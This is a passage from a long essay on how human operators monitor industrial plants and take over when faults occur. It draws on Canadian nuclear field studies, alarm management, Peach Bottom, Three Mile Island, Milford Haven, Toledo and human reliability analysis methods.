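Researchers who sit in a working control room can watch what operators do during the many uneventful hours. The researchers can't introduce a fault and might wait years for a serious one, so they learn a good deal about monitoring but very little about takeovers.

### Two Canadian nuclear plants

In the 1990s Randall Mumaw, Emilie Roth, Kim Vicente and Catherine Burns observed and interviewed operators during normal running at two Canadian nuclear plants. One control room was old and used almost entirely hard-wired instruments. The other was newer, with slightly more computer technology. The team concluded that monitoring a plant in normal operation was more like solving problems than performing a vigilance task. In *Finishing the Interface Design*, a summary of the study, Roth explains that people commonly assumed the reverse and thought normal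 operation was placid.

The team published its full account in 2000 as *There Is More to Monitoring a Nuclear Power Plant than Meets the Eye*. Su and Yurcik (2005) describe the findings in *A Survey and Comparison of Human Monitoring of Complex Networks*. A nuclear control room typically has hundreds of indicators, and operators could monitor thousands of values. At any time some instruments or components were missing, broken, working imperfectly or under repair, so operators had trouble telling what a normal reading was. The same alarm might sound because a component had failed or because someone was repairing it. The instruments were also so close together that operators at a distance struggled to see how near a reading was to its limit.

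Participants in Mackworth's clock test know what a skipped step looks like and only have to catch it. Plant operators can't be given such a clear definition of a fault, because a low flow reading might mean a leak, a faulty gauge or a pump that the day shift has turned off for maintenance. To tell these apart, the operator has to know how the systems affect each other and what work is under way. Nearly all the operators checked the panels and screens regularly, but much of their monitoring consisted of finding out what they should expect to see. To do that, they questioned the outgoing shift, read logs, talked to colleagues out in the plant and walked through it themselves.

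### Changing the alarms and leaving reminders

The operators also changed the control room to suit the day's work. They removed meaningless changes from the displays, obtained information the designers had not provided, and made important readings stand out. Some used the existing equipment to create a new indicator or alarm, and some left themselves physical reminders. Roth and her colleagues call this "finishing the design".

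The operator on the invented night shift could also have set a temporary alarm to sound when the cooling valve reached 60%. It would have gone off before two o'clock, more than two hours before the high-temperature alarm, and she would have had time to find the blocked strainer while the controller was still holding the reactor at 80°C.

Signal detection theory suggests that removing meaningless changes from the display could help operators catch many more faults, even if they were no more alert. If one case in 1,000 is a fault and all errors are equally bad, a cleaner display that raised d′ from 3 to 4 would let an ideal observer catch 61% of faults instead of 21%. Nobody measured d′ in the Canadian plants, so these figures only illustrate the possible gain.

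However, these strategies depend on operators already suspecting a problem. An operator sets a temporary alarm on a valve, for example, because she has some reason to worry about it. The strategies should therefore help most with problems that operators half expect, such as a pump that has run badly all week, and least with rare faults that nobody has thought of.

Carvalho (2006) draws on earlier field studies to argue that some so-called errors and routine violations are ways experts cope with complicated situations. This is close to Hollnagel and Dekker's defence of improvisation, and the Canadian observations give it some support, because operators had good reasons for altering displays that misled them. But an alarm that one shift has adjusted can mislead the next if nobody mentions the change, so a plant that depends on these adjustments also needs careful handovers.

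Roth's conclusion that monitoring is "better cast" as problem-solving than as vigilance convincingly describes how these operators worked. But they may still have had the weaknesses seen in the laboratory. If they could simply keep watch over hundreds of indicators, they would have little need for extra alarms and reminders. These strategies may be evidence that the operators knew their attention was limited and planned around it.

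### A more automated plant

The team then went to a third nuclear plant, which had more automation and more computer displays. *How do operators monitor a complex, dynamic work domain?* (Vicente, 2001) reports that they observed eleven operators there for about 88 hours in total. The operators used many of the same strategies as those in the older plants but usually carried them out differently.

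*More About Operator Monitoring under Normal Operations*, an account of the same observations, gives a reason for the difference. Operators in a hard-wired room have to add to the fixed instruments the designers gave them, while operators at a computer can call up many displays and have to choose the ones that suit the situation. This choice took more knowledge of the interface, as distinct from the plant. The operators also regulated their workload to keep it manageable, which suggests that they could not give everything equal attention even in normal running.

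Staff at Darlington, a nuclear plant in Ontario, had made a similar choice. According to *Control Room Monitoring of Process Conditions*, a paper on a 1997 project there, they had settled on a standard set of displays for steady running at full power. The plant also had a set for upsets, but staff didn't use it because it lacked the information they needed. Operators use the steady-running displays every day, so they can learn which ones work. They have few chances to learn this for upsets, when a poor choice of display would matter most. The crews may well have found what they needed elsewhere, so the unused displays don't prove that they handled upsets badly.

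### When most alarms mean nothing

Bainbridge expected alarms to take over the monitoring that people can't sustain. But if most alarms need no response, the operator has to pick out the few that do, which is another vigilance task.

In the 1990s, the UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), commissioned a survey of alarm systems at chemical and power plants. In an interim paper, *Alarm management in the chemical and power industries*, Bransby and Jenkinson (1997) concluded that how well alarm systems performed was very important to plant safety. In *Alarming performance*, Bransby and Jenkinson (1998) warned that a poor alarm system can make operators miss critical events, and that this had contributed to several major accidents. HSE investigators had found serious alarm problems after the 1994 explosion at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. According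 to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, the survey report concluded that such problems were widespread in industry and preventable.

This extends the Canadian finding about nuisance alarms to other industries and shifts some of the responsibility from operators to the people who configure their alarms. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* says operators should have time to carry out a defined response to an alarm, so an alarm with no defined response doesn't meet that criterion, however alert the operator is.

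One reason for the excess of alarms is the move to computers. Control Global's *Fitting the Workplace to the Worker*, a trade press article, reports that operators lost the overall view the old panels gave them, and that plants tried to compensate with more screens and alarms. A plant might go from 150 alarm lights to more than 2,000 computer alarms. These are rough figures for a common pattern, and they don't measure how often the configured alarms sound.

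The figures from Elkem's silicon works in Bremanger are more recent and do measure how often alarms sounded. If the old total of 5,000 a day was spread evenly over the ten or so small control rooms, each had an alarm about every three minutes, compared with every ten minutes in the new control room. This supports the view that plants can prevent much of the noise. But this is one company's success, and a fall in alarms doesn't show whether operators now catch more faults. To judge that, we would need to know whether the works had removed useless alarms and kept the useful ones.

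### Operators asleep at Peach Bottom

The Canadian studies found operators working hard at monitoring. By contrast, on 24 March 1987 the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, received information that operators at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania had been sleeping on duty. A week later it ordered the plant's Unit 3 to shut down within 36 hours. Unit 2 was already shut down for refuelling.

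The first findings, reported in the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987), were that for at least five months one or more of the control-room staff, including licensed operators, senior operators and shift supervisors, had periodically slept or otherwise neglected their duties, particularly between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m. Stello (1988), the NRC's executive director for operations, adds in *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* that operators had at times left the control-room area unattended, played video games and read material unrelated to the job. An NRC official testified that a shift superintendent and three of the four reactor operators once dozed at the same time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million*.

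The causes included fatigue and management, so this does not prove that nobody can watch a quiet plant all night. The worst shift fell in the hours when people are naturally sleepiest, and many American nuclear operators rotated between day, evening and night work. The NRC also found that everyone from the shift supervisors to the senior plant managers either knew about the behaviour and condoned it, or should have known and stopped it.

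In *Case Study*, a 1991 chapter on nuclear control-room operators, the US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, blamed a breakdown in management combined with fatigue and disrupted body rhythms. The office also wrote that monitoring requires "low-level, sustained vigilance but no physical activity" and can itself make people sleepy or tired. The monitoring work plausibly contributed, but the office didn't estimate how much.

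Operators monitored the same instruments on every shift but slept mostly at night, which suggests that monitoring alone was not enough to make them sleep. Managers also supervised the night shift less, however, so the timing can't separate the effects of sleepiness and weak supervision. The NRC found some inattention on other shifts too, so the body clock can't explain all of it.

*Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group critical of nuclear safety, argues that the staff slept deliberately and that managers knew about the practice and tolerated it. The NRC's findings about management are consistent with this. So is the number of people involved, which is too large to blame on a few unusually lazy individuals. The NRC planned to fine 33 present or former operators between $500 and $1,000 each, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Operators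 Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed*.

If the sleeping was deliberate, Peach Bottom is weak evidence about the vigilance decrement, which concerns people who are trying to watch and still miss things. It may be better evidence about incentives. The sleeping led to no accident, and for at least five months managers had no obvious operational reason to intervene. Yin and colleagues' model predicts that effort will fall when it rarely changes the result, although in principle these operators risked their licences and their safety. Tedious work probably made sleeping more tempting, and managers removed the main reason to resist by not intervening.

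The company changed so much before the NRC let the plant restart in 1989 that, even if operators stayed awake afterwards, nobody could tell from the remedies which cause had mattered most. An NRC memo from March of that year, filed with Stello's paper, lists new managers from shift level up to the chief executive, about half of them from outside the company. The company had also begun to promote people for performance instead of seniority, and had improved the control boards. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989) mentions a new shift rotation and less comfortable chairs.

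In a notice to the whole industry, which dealt mainly with professional conduct, the NRC reminded plants that operators must give the reactor their full attention "at all times", and that plants must prohibit radios, games and reading unrelated to the job. The MIT experiment gives some support to the ban on distractions, since people without phones or books cleared the alarm more often. Full attention throughout a shift is much harder to require, given how quickly detection declines in the laboratory. The Office of Technology Assessment was more practical, passing on experts' advice to vary operators' tasks every two hours, give them physical work at night, and let them take breaks away from the control panel.

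### Missed faults and quieter plants

Neither the Canadian observers nor the NRC's investigators could say what share of faults operators miss. If a plant has one serious hidden fault a year, the 88 hours of observation at the third plant had about a 1% chance of including its start. To see twenty such faults, a researcher would have to observe one control room around the clock for about twenty years. The researcher would also need an independent way to find the faults operators missed, such as comparing the plant's computer records with what the crew did.

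Being observed probably also changes how operators work. An operator is unlikely to fall asleep with a researcher beside him, and may check more readings than usual. The Canadian studies are therefore better evidence of what skilled monitoring looks like than of how often it happens on an ordinary night. At Peach Bottom, staff slept openly enough for their supervisors to know, but the regulator learned of it only when someone reported it.

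The Canadian findings may not carry over to plants that leave operators less to do. The operators' strategies depended on knowing which instruments were unreliable, what repairs were under way and how the systems affected one another. They kept that knowledge up to date by working with the plant all day, talking to field staff and walking around. Remote operators of a microreactor with almost nobody on site would lose many of these sources of information. Control Global describes a similar, earlier loss in process plants, when companies combined their control rooms and radio replaced face-to-face conversations between control-room and field operators.

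On the other hand, a new plant should have fewer broken instruments and could have far fewer nuisance alarms, so its operators would have less to work around. Operators at the third Canadian plant also kept many of the old strategies despite having more automation, which gives some reason for optimism. But that plant was only modestly more automated than the others, and all of them had crews on site. The comparison doesn't show whether one person supervising several reactors from a distance would still know enough to set an extra alarm on the right valve.

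## Accident investigations

Accident investigators use plant data, recordings and interviews to reconstruct what the crew saw, believed and did. In three well-documented accidents, one at a nuclear plant and two at refineries, they found that the crews were busy but misunderstood what the plant was doing, partly because of misleading instrument readings. They found little sign that people had simply stopped paying attention.

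### Three Mile Island, 1979

At 4:00:36 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators began to stop at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which was running at 97% power. The steam generators could no longer draw enough heat from the reactor's cooling water, which grew hotter and expanded. A relief valve opened automatically to lower the pressure, and eight seconds after the first pump stopped, the reactor shut itself down. Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown, at first about 6% as much as before, so the reactor still needed cooling.

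Five seconds later the relief valve should have closed, but it stuck open and cooling water began to escape. The valve's light on the control panel went out, and the operators thought this meant the valve had shut. The President's Commission, the official inquiry into the accident, found that the light showed only that the valve had been sent a signal to close.

The operators also relied on the water level in the pressuriser, a tank with water at the bottom and steam at the top. Normally this level is a good guide to how much water the whole system holds. But once the pressure had fallen far enough, water in the reactor began to boil. The steam pushed water up into the pressuriser, so the level there rose while the system was losing water.

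| Time | What happened in the plant | What the operators saw or believed | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4:00 | Relief valve stuck open | Its light was out, so they thought it had closed | Started a pump to add water |
| 4:02 | Pressure fell and emergency pumps started automatically | Pressuriser level was rising, so they thought the system was nearly full | By about 4:05, cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to under 100 |
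| 4:06 | Water in the reactor began to boil | Pressuriser level rose further | Drained water from the system |
| 4:11 | Escaped water collected under the reactor building | An alarm showed high water there, but they didn't know its source | Stopped pumping it out at about 4:39 |
| 5:00 | Main coolant pumps shook because they were pumping steam | They feared damage to the pumps | Turned off all four by 5:41 |
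| 6:22 | The leak had lasted 2 hours and 22 minutes | | Closed a backup valve, called the block valve, and stopped the leak |

The operators turned a small fault into a serious accident by reducing the flow of emergency water. If they had left the emergency pumps alone, the open valve would have been little more than an inconvenience. They had been trained never to let the system fill completely, because its pressure would then be hard to control. Edward Frederick, the operator who cut the flow, told the inquiry that the fast-rising water level had convinced him the pumps were adding too much. More than a third of the cooling water escaped in the first 100 minutes.

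Bainbridge worried mainly about operators who must rescue a plant when its automation reaches a limit. In this accident, the automation was doing the right thing and the operators overruled it. Her other argument, that people can only judge whether a machine's decision looks acceptable, applies better here, because the decision didn't look acceptable to a crew watching the pressuriser.

The clearest monitoring lapse came fourteen seconds into the accident. An operator saw that the emergency pumps for the steam generators had started, but he missed two lights showing that a closed valve blocked each line. A yellow maintenance tag covered one light, and nobody knows why he missed the other. Craig Faust, another operator, found the closed valves after eight minutes and opened them. The delay added to the confusion but made no significant difference to the outcome.

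Overload explains the first minutes better than the two hours that followed. About 100 alarms went off within minutes, and Faust later said he would have liked to throw away the alarm panel because it gave the crew no useful information. But the leak continued for another hour and a half after senior staff began arriving at about 4:45. George Kunder, the superintendent of technical support, had never seen the pressuriser level so high while the pressure was low, and the operators had never met that combination in the plant or in simulator training.

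The operators did look at a reading that could have revealed the leak. Under one procedure, a temperature of 93°C in the pipe below the relief valve indicated an open valve. But a valve there had been leaking slightly for some time, and William Zewe, the shift supervisor, remembered ordinary readings close to that limit. He recalled a reading of about 110°C on the morning of the accident and attributed it to heat left over from the relief valve's brief opening. The recorded temperature reached 141°C. In signal detection theory, the old leak had lowered d′ by bringing the normal reading closer to the faulty one.

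Another procedure called for closing the block valve at 54°C, so the plant had apparently been running outside its own rules. A wish to keep producing electricity may explain why managers tolerated the leak, but not why the operators cut the emergency water, since the reactor had already shut down. The strongest explanations are a misleading light and training that gave the operators the wrong idea of what the pressuriser level meant.

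The plant's operators had performed above the national average in the licensing process, according to the online publication BTW Media, which cites the inquiry. It also reports that in September 1977 the same kind of valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a plant with the same make of reactor. Pressure fell, the pressuriser level rose, and the operators interrupted the emergency water before they closed the block valve. The core was not damaged. When two crews at different plants make the same mistake, the cause is more likely to be something they shared, such as their training and displays, than one crew's carelessness. The Halden experiment with the stuck relief valve also supports this explanation, since some of its licensed crews never discovered the block valve.

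### Milford Haven, 1994

The operators at Three Mile Island made their worst decision within five minutes of the start of the accident, while operators at Texaco's Milford Haven refinery had about five hours to find the fault and didn't find it.

A thunderstorm passed over the refinery between 7:20 and 9:00 am on Sunday 24 July 1994. Lightning cut the power for 0.4 seconds and set fire to vapour escaping from the unit that distils crude oil. Operators shut down that unit and, during the morning, all the others in the cracking complex except the catalytic cracker, which turns heavy oil into fuel ingredients. The cracker briefly lost its feed just before 8:00, and its flows became unsteady.

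After the disturbance, an outlet valve on one of the cracker's vessels stuck shut. According to HSE's short case summary, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, the control system showed the valve as open. Pumps kept sending flammable liquid into the vessel, and once it was full, the liquid could leave only through the pressure relief system, which led to the flare where the refinery burns off waste gas.

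The unit's gas compressor then stopped, which sent still more material to the flare, and the operators tried to restart the compressor. A drum that should have caught any liquid on its way to the flare overfilled. Liquid entered a corroded outlet pipe meant only for gas, and the pipe burst. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped, drifted to a heater 110 metres away and exploded at 13:23. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre records 26 minor injuries and no deaths. Luckily, it was a Sunday and few people were on site.

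The valve indicator misled the operators much as the light had at Three Mile Island, but it wasn't their only source of information. If a hundred tonnes of liquid an hour go into a vessel and none comes out, the vessel is filling. An operator who compared the two flows would have had good reason to suspect the valve. HSE found that the screens gave no overview of the process, so operators would have had to compare the flows themselves during a plant-wide upset. The Joint Research Centre's lessons from HSE's investigation include training staff to make such simple quantity checks and displaying a summary of what goes in and out.

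This is good evidence for Bainbridge's view that operators need to understand how the process behaves in order to take over. It also qualifies her suggestion that people decide better if they have time to look around, because hours of looking may not help much if no display brings the relevant readings together and nobody has practised combining them.

The alarms made things worse. According to HSE's full investigation report of 1997, two operators faced 275 alarms in the last eleven minutes before the explosion. That is about one every two and a half seconds, too fast even to read. These alarms help explain why the operators didn't stop the accident at the end, when the flare drum was overfilling, but they came too late to explain the failure to find the closed valve during the previous hours. Earlier alarms may have had a similar effect, but the count covers only the last eleven minutes.

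HSE also lists "attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down". A refinery unit is close to Bainbridge's case of a process that people can stop, so the operators could have shut it down without finding the fault. The automatic shutdowns covered three areas that engineers had identified as critical: the cracker's main reaction system, the compressor and the power-recovery equipment. They didn't cover the vessel with the stuck valve, so people had to decide when the upset had lasted long enough to justify a shutdown.

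It is less clear why they carried on. The summaries don't report that anyone pressed them to, and operators who think a unit is recovering have reason to keep it going even without pressure. The evidence that cost mattered is better for a decision made years earlier. Marsh's one-page analysis, *Flare Knockout Drum Outlet Line Rupture* (2020), explains that the refinery had replaced the flare drum's fast automatic pump-out with a slower system that recycled the liquid, to lose less of it. The drum could therefore handle less liquid on the day of the accident. HSE's investigators found no recorded safety assessment of the change.

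### Toledo, 2022

On the evening of 19 September 2022, water was building up in a drum at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, after an operator had partly closed a valve. The drum collects naphtha, a flammable liquid distilled from crude oil. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) explains that a new instrument for measuring the water read 69% when water began to spill into the naphtha outlet, whereas the old one had read 100%. Nobody had told the operators about the difference. The reading climbed to 69% and stayed there from about 11:45 pm because the extra water was spilling over, so even an operator who watched it all night would have seen an almost flat line.

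By morning the water had upset equipment downstream. A relief valve began opening and closing so violently that it shook the pipes around it. At 7:48 am the operators outside asked to bypass that section, but the coordinator in the control room did not agree until 7:55. A leak had started at 7:54, and the operators could no longer reach the bypass valve. At 8:12 a drain pipe broke off, and the crew shut down the unit that normally treated the naphtha.

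The tower that distilled the crude oil kept running, although its naphtha could now go only to storage. Its pressure rose high enough to open relief valves at least eleven times during the day shift. In the afternoon, managers and engineers discussed shutting the tower down or circulating oil through it without fresh feed, but decided to do neither. One of them summarised the meeting in an email but never sent it. The investigators found no evidence that the night shift, which arrived at about 4:30 pm, received the advice.

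| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5:10 pm | A control-room operator has cut off all the light crude oil, hoping to reduce the flow of naphtha. The sudden change upsets the tower |
| About 5:40 | The naphtha drum goes from 47% to 89% full in five minutes. An operator opens a valve to send the excess to a gas plant that is out of service |
| 6:09 | The gas plant overflows into a drum that supplies fuel gas to the refinery's furnaces |
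| 6:16 | An operator notices the fuel gas drum's alarm, which went off at 6:10, and radios the outside operators, who start draining it |
| 6:20 | Smoke from a furnace shows that liquid has reached it |
| 6:27 | The coordinator orders the whole refinery to shut down |
| 6:39 | A detector near the fuel gas drum finds enough vapour in the air to burn. Its control-room alarm is disabled by mistake |
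| 6:46 | The vapour ignites |
| 7:04 | A control-room operator realises where the naphtha is coming from and closes the valve opened at about 5:40 |

Two brothers, Ben and Max Morrissey, died from their burns. One was an outside operator and the other a trainee. The control room had told the crew to drain the fuel gas drum as fast as they could, and the brothers stayed to finish after their colleagues left to check other equipment. Shortly before 6:39, without anyone in the control room knowing, they removed a cover from a valve on the side of the drum and let the liquid run onto the ground.

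Other operators told the investigators that they had thought the liquid was a mixture of water and amine, a chemical used to clean the gas. This mixture, which doesn't burn, was what usually got into the drum. One level instrument, calibrated for the heavier mixture, read about 67% when the drum was full of naphtha. After somebody opened a small valve beside that instrument, the reading fell to zero, which gave the false impression that the drum was emptying. Naphtha was flowing in almost twice as fast as the main drain to the flare could remove it.

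Between 6:50 am and 6:49 pm the control system recorded 3,712 alarms, or about 52 every ten minutes. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board treats more than ten in ten minutes as too many for a person to respond to effectively. It concludes that with fewer alarms the night shift might have traced the overflow and stopped it, and it is right to be cautious. The six-minute delay before anyone reacted to the fuel gas drum's alarm suggests overload, but the operators did then notice the alarm and responded as they usually did. One explained that he would radio the outside operators about a high level and then see it go away. This time the well-practised response dealt with the symptom but not the cause, an open valve that the control room itself could operate.

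The night shift at Toledo lacked facts that would have made the overflow easier to foresee. They did not know that the day shift had closed the gas plant's bottom outlet, which made the plant fill faster than they would have expected. A bypass line also remained open between the gas plant and the fuel gas drum. The operators were out of the loop mainly because the previous shift had been running the process and the handover left out information they needed. The coordinator told investigators that he had never seen the refinery run in that state and had no technical guidance for it. Canadian nuclear operators began their shifts by questioning the people they relieved, and at Toledo such questions could have revealed the closed outlet.

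As for production, the operator who opened the valve said that one aim was to avoid tripping a compressor, which would have shut down another unit. The managers' reasons are harder to establish. The investigators conclude that the managers had not grasped how serious the situation was, and one control-room operator thought of it as a "normal upset". Some employees said they felt free to stop unsafe work and had done so before. This suggests misjudgement more than orders to keep going, although people who expect a shutdown to be expensive may underestimate the risk even if nobody tells them to keep going.

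None of the three accidents shows how well people notice a fault after six uneventful hours. The first alarms at Three Mile Island came within seconds, the storm at Milford Haven affected the whole refinery, and the Toledo operators had been dealing with upsets all day. The accidents are much stronger evidence that people struggle to take over than that they miss rare faults through inattention.

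### Knowing how it ended

Accident reports make the diagnosis look easier than it was, because readers see the important signals in order. At Three Mile Island, investigators read the plant's data already knowing which valve had stuck. The alarm for water under the reactor building now looks decisive, but for the crew it was one of more than a hundred alarms.

Hindsight also affects judgements about when to stop. After the accident, Toledo's new owner wrote a procedure that defines when operators must shut the tower down or put it on circulation. The investigators point out that following it would have stopped the tower before noon on the day of the fire. This supports the procedure only if the tower seldom reached those limits on days that ended safely. If it often did, the rule would cause many unnecessary shutdowns, and managers would be tempted to ignore it. The accident report does not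 include how often the tower reached those limits on safe days.

Investigators can establish what operators did with more certainty than what they believed. Recorders show the minute when the operators at Three Mile Island closed the block valve, but their reason remains in dispute. Leland Rogers, the reactor manufacturer's representative, remembered asking about the valve in a telephone call shortly after six. Frederick testified that a supervisor from the next shift had suggested closing it, and also that he and his colleagues had run out of other ideas. If Rogers or the supervisor prompted the decision, the case shows the value of having someone new look at the problem, but if the crew closed the valve because they had run out of other ideas, they ended the leak without having diagnosed it. At Toledo, the two people whose beliefs mattered most had died, so the investigators could say only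 that the two "may have believed" the liquid was the amine mixture and not naphtha.

The larger problem is that accident reports leave out the takeovers that crews handle well. Suppose crews across an industry face 1,000 difficult takeovers and handle 980 of them well. Investigators write full reports on the 20 failures and none on the rest. If better training halves the failures, there will be 10 reports instead of 20, but every report will still describe a failure. Nobody counts all takeovers, so investigators cannot calculate a failure rate from accident reports. The same gap affects reports on crashes of automated cars and incidents with AI agents.

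Because accident investigations leave out successful takeovers, it is also hard to rank causes. All three crews faced far more alarms than they could use, but almost any serious upset sets off many alarms. Finding an alarm flood in every accident would be strong evidence that floods do harm if only 10% of successful takeovers happened during one, but weak evidence if 90% did. The same problem applies to misleading instruments, because crews presumably sometimes notice that a reading is wrong and carry on without any investigation.

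Accident reports are useful for showing how a failure can happen. One carefully reconstructed case is enough to prove that a licensed crew can fail to find an open valve even with more than two hours to think.

### When operators got it right

The Toledo refinery had a very similar overflow in November 2019. After a loss of steam pressure across the site, the naphtha drum began to overfill, and a control-room operator opened the same valve to the gas plant. Naphtha ran through the bypass into the fuel gas drum, but the 2019 operators found the source and closed the valve before any liquid reached the furnaces. The refinery still had no written instructions for a high level in that drum in 2022, so the 2019 crew were almost certainly improvising. They probably prevented furnace fires or an explosion.

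The gas plant filled more slowly in 2019 because its bottom outlet was open, which gave that crew longer to think than the 2022 crew had. A control-room operator had also created the danger by opening the valve. The two events therefore show only that operators could solve this problem under somewhat easier conditions, not that one crew was better than the other.

Operators had another success on the morning of the fatal fire. While the pipes were shaking, an outside operator decided something was bound to break and told his colleagues to get the fixed water cannons ready. When the drain pipe broke off, they sprayed the leak with large amounts of water, which the investigators think probably kept it from igniting. About 29 tonnes of naphtha escaped that morning, compared with 11 tonnes in the evening and 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons at Milford Haven.

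This supports Hollnagel and Dekker's argument that people prevent accidents in ways a system's designers never planned. It also shows when improvising is likely to work. The outside operators could see and hear the pipe failing, and spraying water was a sensible precaution whatever the cause. The brothers also improvised that evening, but they may have been wrong about what was in the drum, and they died as a result of what they tried.

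The operators' successful response to the 2019 overflow is well documented mainly because a fatal accident followed it. In 2016, engineers designing the gas plant considered an automatic control that would close the naphtha valve when the plant got too full, but judged it unnecessary. The refinery still added no automatic protection after the 2019 overflow, so the next crew also had to rely on their own response.

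## Reliability figures and plant design rules

Designers need to know how likely a crew is to fail at a takeover so they can decide whether to rely on a person or pay for an automatic system. They get this number from human reliability analysis, which estimates the probability that people will fail at each task a plant depends on. Accident reports can't supply it. *Some Insights for Assessing Diagnosis Error Probabilities of Operators in Advanced MCRs* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2018) reports that human error caused 131 of the 728 incidents at South Korean nuclear plants between 1978 and 2017, but that share, 18%, isn't the probability that a crew will fail next time.

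### The diagnosis curve

Guttmann and Swain set out the best-known method, THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction), in the *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis with Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1983), which they wrote for the NRC and which engineers also know as NUREG/CR-1278. It treats diagnosis as a race against the clock. These are its standard figures for a control-room crew facing one abnormal event:

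| Time available for diagnosis | Chance that the crew fails to diagnose the event |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | Nearly 1 |
| 10 minutes | 0.1 |
| 20 minutes | 0.01 |
| 30 minutes | 0.001 |
| 1 hour | 0.0001 |
| About a day | 0.00001 |

The figures are medians with wide uncertainty ranges. At thirty minutes, the handbook's range extends a factor of ten either side of the median, from one failure in 100 to one in 10,000. The figures rest mainly on expert judgement. The data behind THERP as a whole were sparse, dated largely from the 1960s and came mostly from outside the nuclear industry.

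Kim and colleagues explain that the clock starts when the operators notice something abnormal, so the curve covers the takeover but not the monitoring before it. For the operator on the invented night shift, the clock would start at four o'clock, when the alarm sounded, and the hours in which she could have noticed the valve creeping open would not count. Of the ten minutes before the trip, opening the bypass and waiting for the extra water took four. That left six for diagnosis, which would put her chance of failure somewhere above 0.1.

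Besides diagnosis, the calculation covers errors in carrying out the emergency procedure. In a companion guide from the NRC, an analyst talks through the procedure with someone who knows it, breaks it into steps and gives each step an error probability, typically about one in 1,000. In a procedure with twenty such steps, the chance of at least one error is about 2%. In the guide's worked example, a small leak of cooling water, the analyst does not lower the estimated chance of error when more people join the three licensed operators, because newcomers are likely to follow the shift supervisor's line of thought. Three Mile Island supports that caution, since the leak there continued for an hour and a half after senior staff began to arrive.

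### Crews against the curve

Simulators can supply the count of successes that accident reports lack. Kim and colleagues assembled 18 diagnosis tasks from a Korean training simulator and from HAMMLAB in Halden, and counted how many licensed crews reached the right decision in time. They then used the results to update the THERP curve. Three pairs of tasks allowed the same time and had opposite outcomes:

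| Time available | Crews that failed the easier task | Crews that failed the harder task | Chance of failure on the updated curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 0 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 0.1 |
| 32 minutes | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0.0007 |
| 100 minutes | 0 of 7 | 9 of 9 | 0.00007 |

Eleven of the 18 tasks allowed more than half an hour. Crews failed these tasks 22 times in 101 attempts, whereas the handbook's curve predicts at most 0.1 failures. Three tasks accounted for 19 of the 22 failures. The time available evidently matters less than whether the crew understands the situation, and crews that start with the wrong idea may keep it until the scenario ends.

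Some of these scenarios were deliberately complex, so 22% is not an estimate of how often crews fail in general. When all nine crews fail, the cause may also be a procedure they share or a strict definition of success.

Nine failures out of nine left the updated curve at only seven in 100,000. Kim and colleagues used Bayesian updating, which starts from a prior belief and shifts it according to new evidence, and their prior was the THERP curve. They also adjusted the observed rates for conditions such as stress and poor training, but the largest single adjustment they report is a factor of about nine, which is too small to explain the gap. Beyond thirty minutes, the updated curve mostly repeats the old one. The evidence moved it more at shorter times, where crews did better than the handbook's figures below ten minutes and worse between ten and thirty. At twenty minutes, the updated chance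 of failure is about 0.023, against 0.01 in the handbook.

Experiments of this size couldn't confirm the low figures. When no crew failed, Kim and colleagues estimated the failure probability as the value that would give a 50% chance of seeing no failures. With 14 crews, that is about 5%. To reach an estimate of one in 1,000 this way, a laboratory would need to test 693 crews without a failure.

A second set of Korean data is less alarming. Jung (2024), in *Investigation of Human Performance in Diagnosing Unexpected Events at Nuclear Power Plants*, analysed 105 training runs by 12 crews. The crews took 5.3 to 10.4 minutes on average, depending on the type of accident, to work through the procedures that lead to a diagnosis. Fifteen runs included a wrong or late diagnosis. This happened in none of the 21 runs with simple, obvious symptoms, but in three of the four runs of the slowest scenario,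 in which a safety system also failed. Instructors stepped in when time ran out, so Jung doesn't count the fifteen as final failures. Still, an estimate of one failure in ten when crews have ten minutes looks about right for a mixture of such events and too optimistic for the hard ones. These crews also knew they were in a training session.

### What the NRC's newer methods use

A method called IDHEAS-ECA, which the NRC developed for its own risk decisions, no longer reads a single probability off a curve. It combines two. One is the chance that the crew needs more time than it has, which we can call Pt. The other, Pc, is the chance that the crew fails even with enough time:

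chance of failure = 1 − (1 − Pt)(1 − Pc)

Suppose a crew needs ten minutes on average, with a standard deviation of three, and has fifteen minutes available. If its times follow a bell curve, Pt is about 5%. With a Pc of 1%, the total is nearly 6%. With thirty minutes available, Pt falls almost to zero, but the total falls only to 1%, which is ten times the THERP figure for the same time. More time then stops helping unless the analyst can identify something that would make the crew notice its mistake. This fits the simulator results much better.

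To estimate Pc, the analyst considers failures to detect the problem, understand it, decide what to do, carry out the decision, or coordinate between teams. Conditions such as stress and complexity raise or lower the probability of each, as Park, Boring and Ulrich (2024) explain in *Simulator Data Analysis to Inform Digitalized Environment Impacts on Human Reliability*. The NRC had asked them how automation, and operators' checks on themselves and each other, affect errors in fully digital control rooms. Because they had a year, they reanalysed existing data from licensed Korean crews and from students on simplified simulators. The NRC was still looking for basic data on automation in 2024, more than forty years after THERP.

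Reliability figures also depend on expert judgement. According to the NRC, a structured panel of experts estimated the error probabilities for the version of IDHEAS that covers accidents at a running plant. SPAR-H, a simpler worksheet method that NRC analysts also use, starts from a one-in-100 chance of a failed diagnosis and multiplies it by factors for conditions such as time, stress and training. Earlier NRC research compared asking experts which of two errors is more likely with asking them for a probability directly. Estimates from either method are only as good as the experts' experience, and hardly anyone has much experience of serious accidents.

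### One failure in ten

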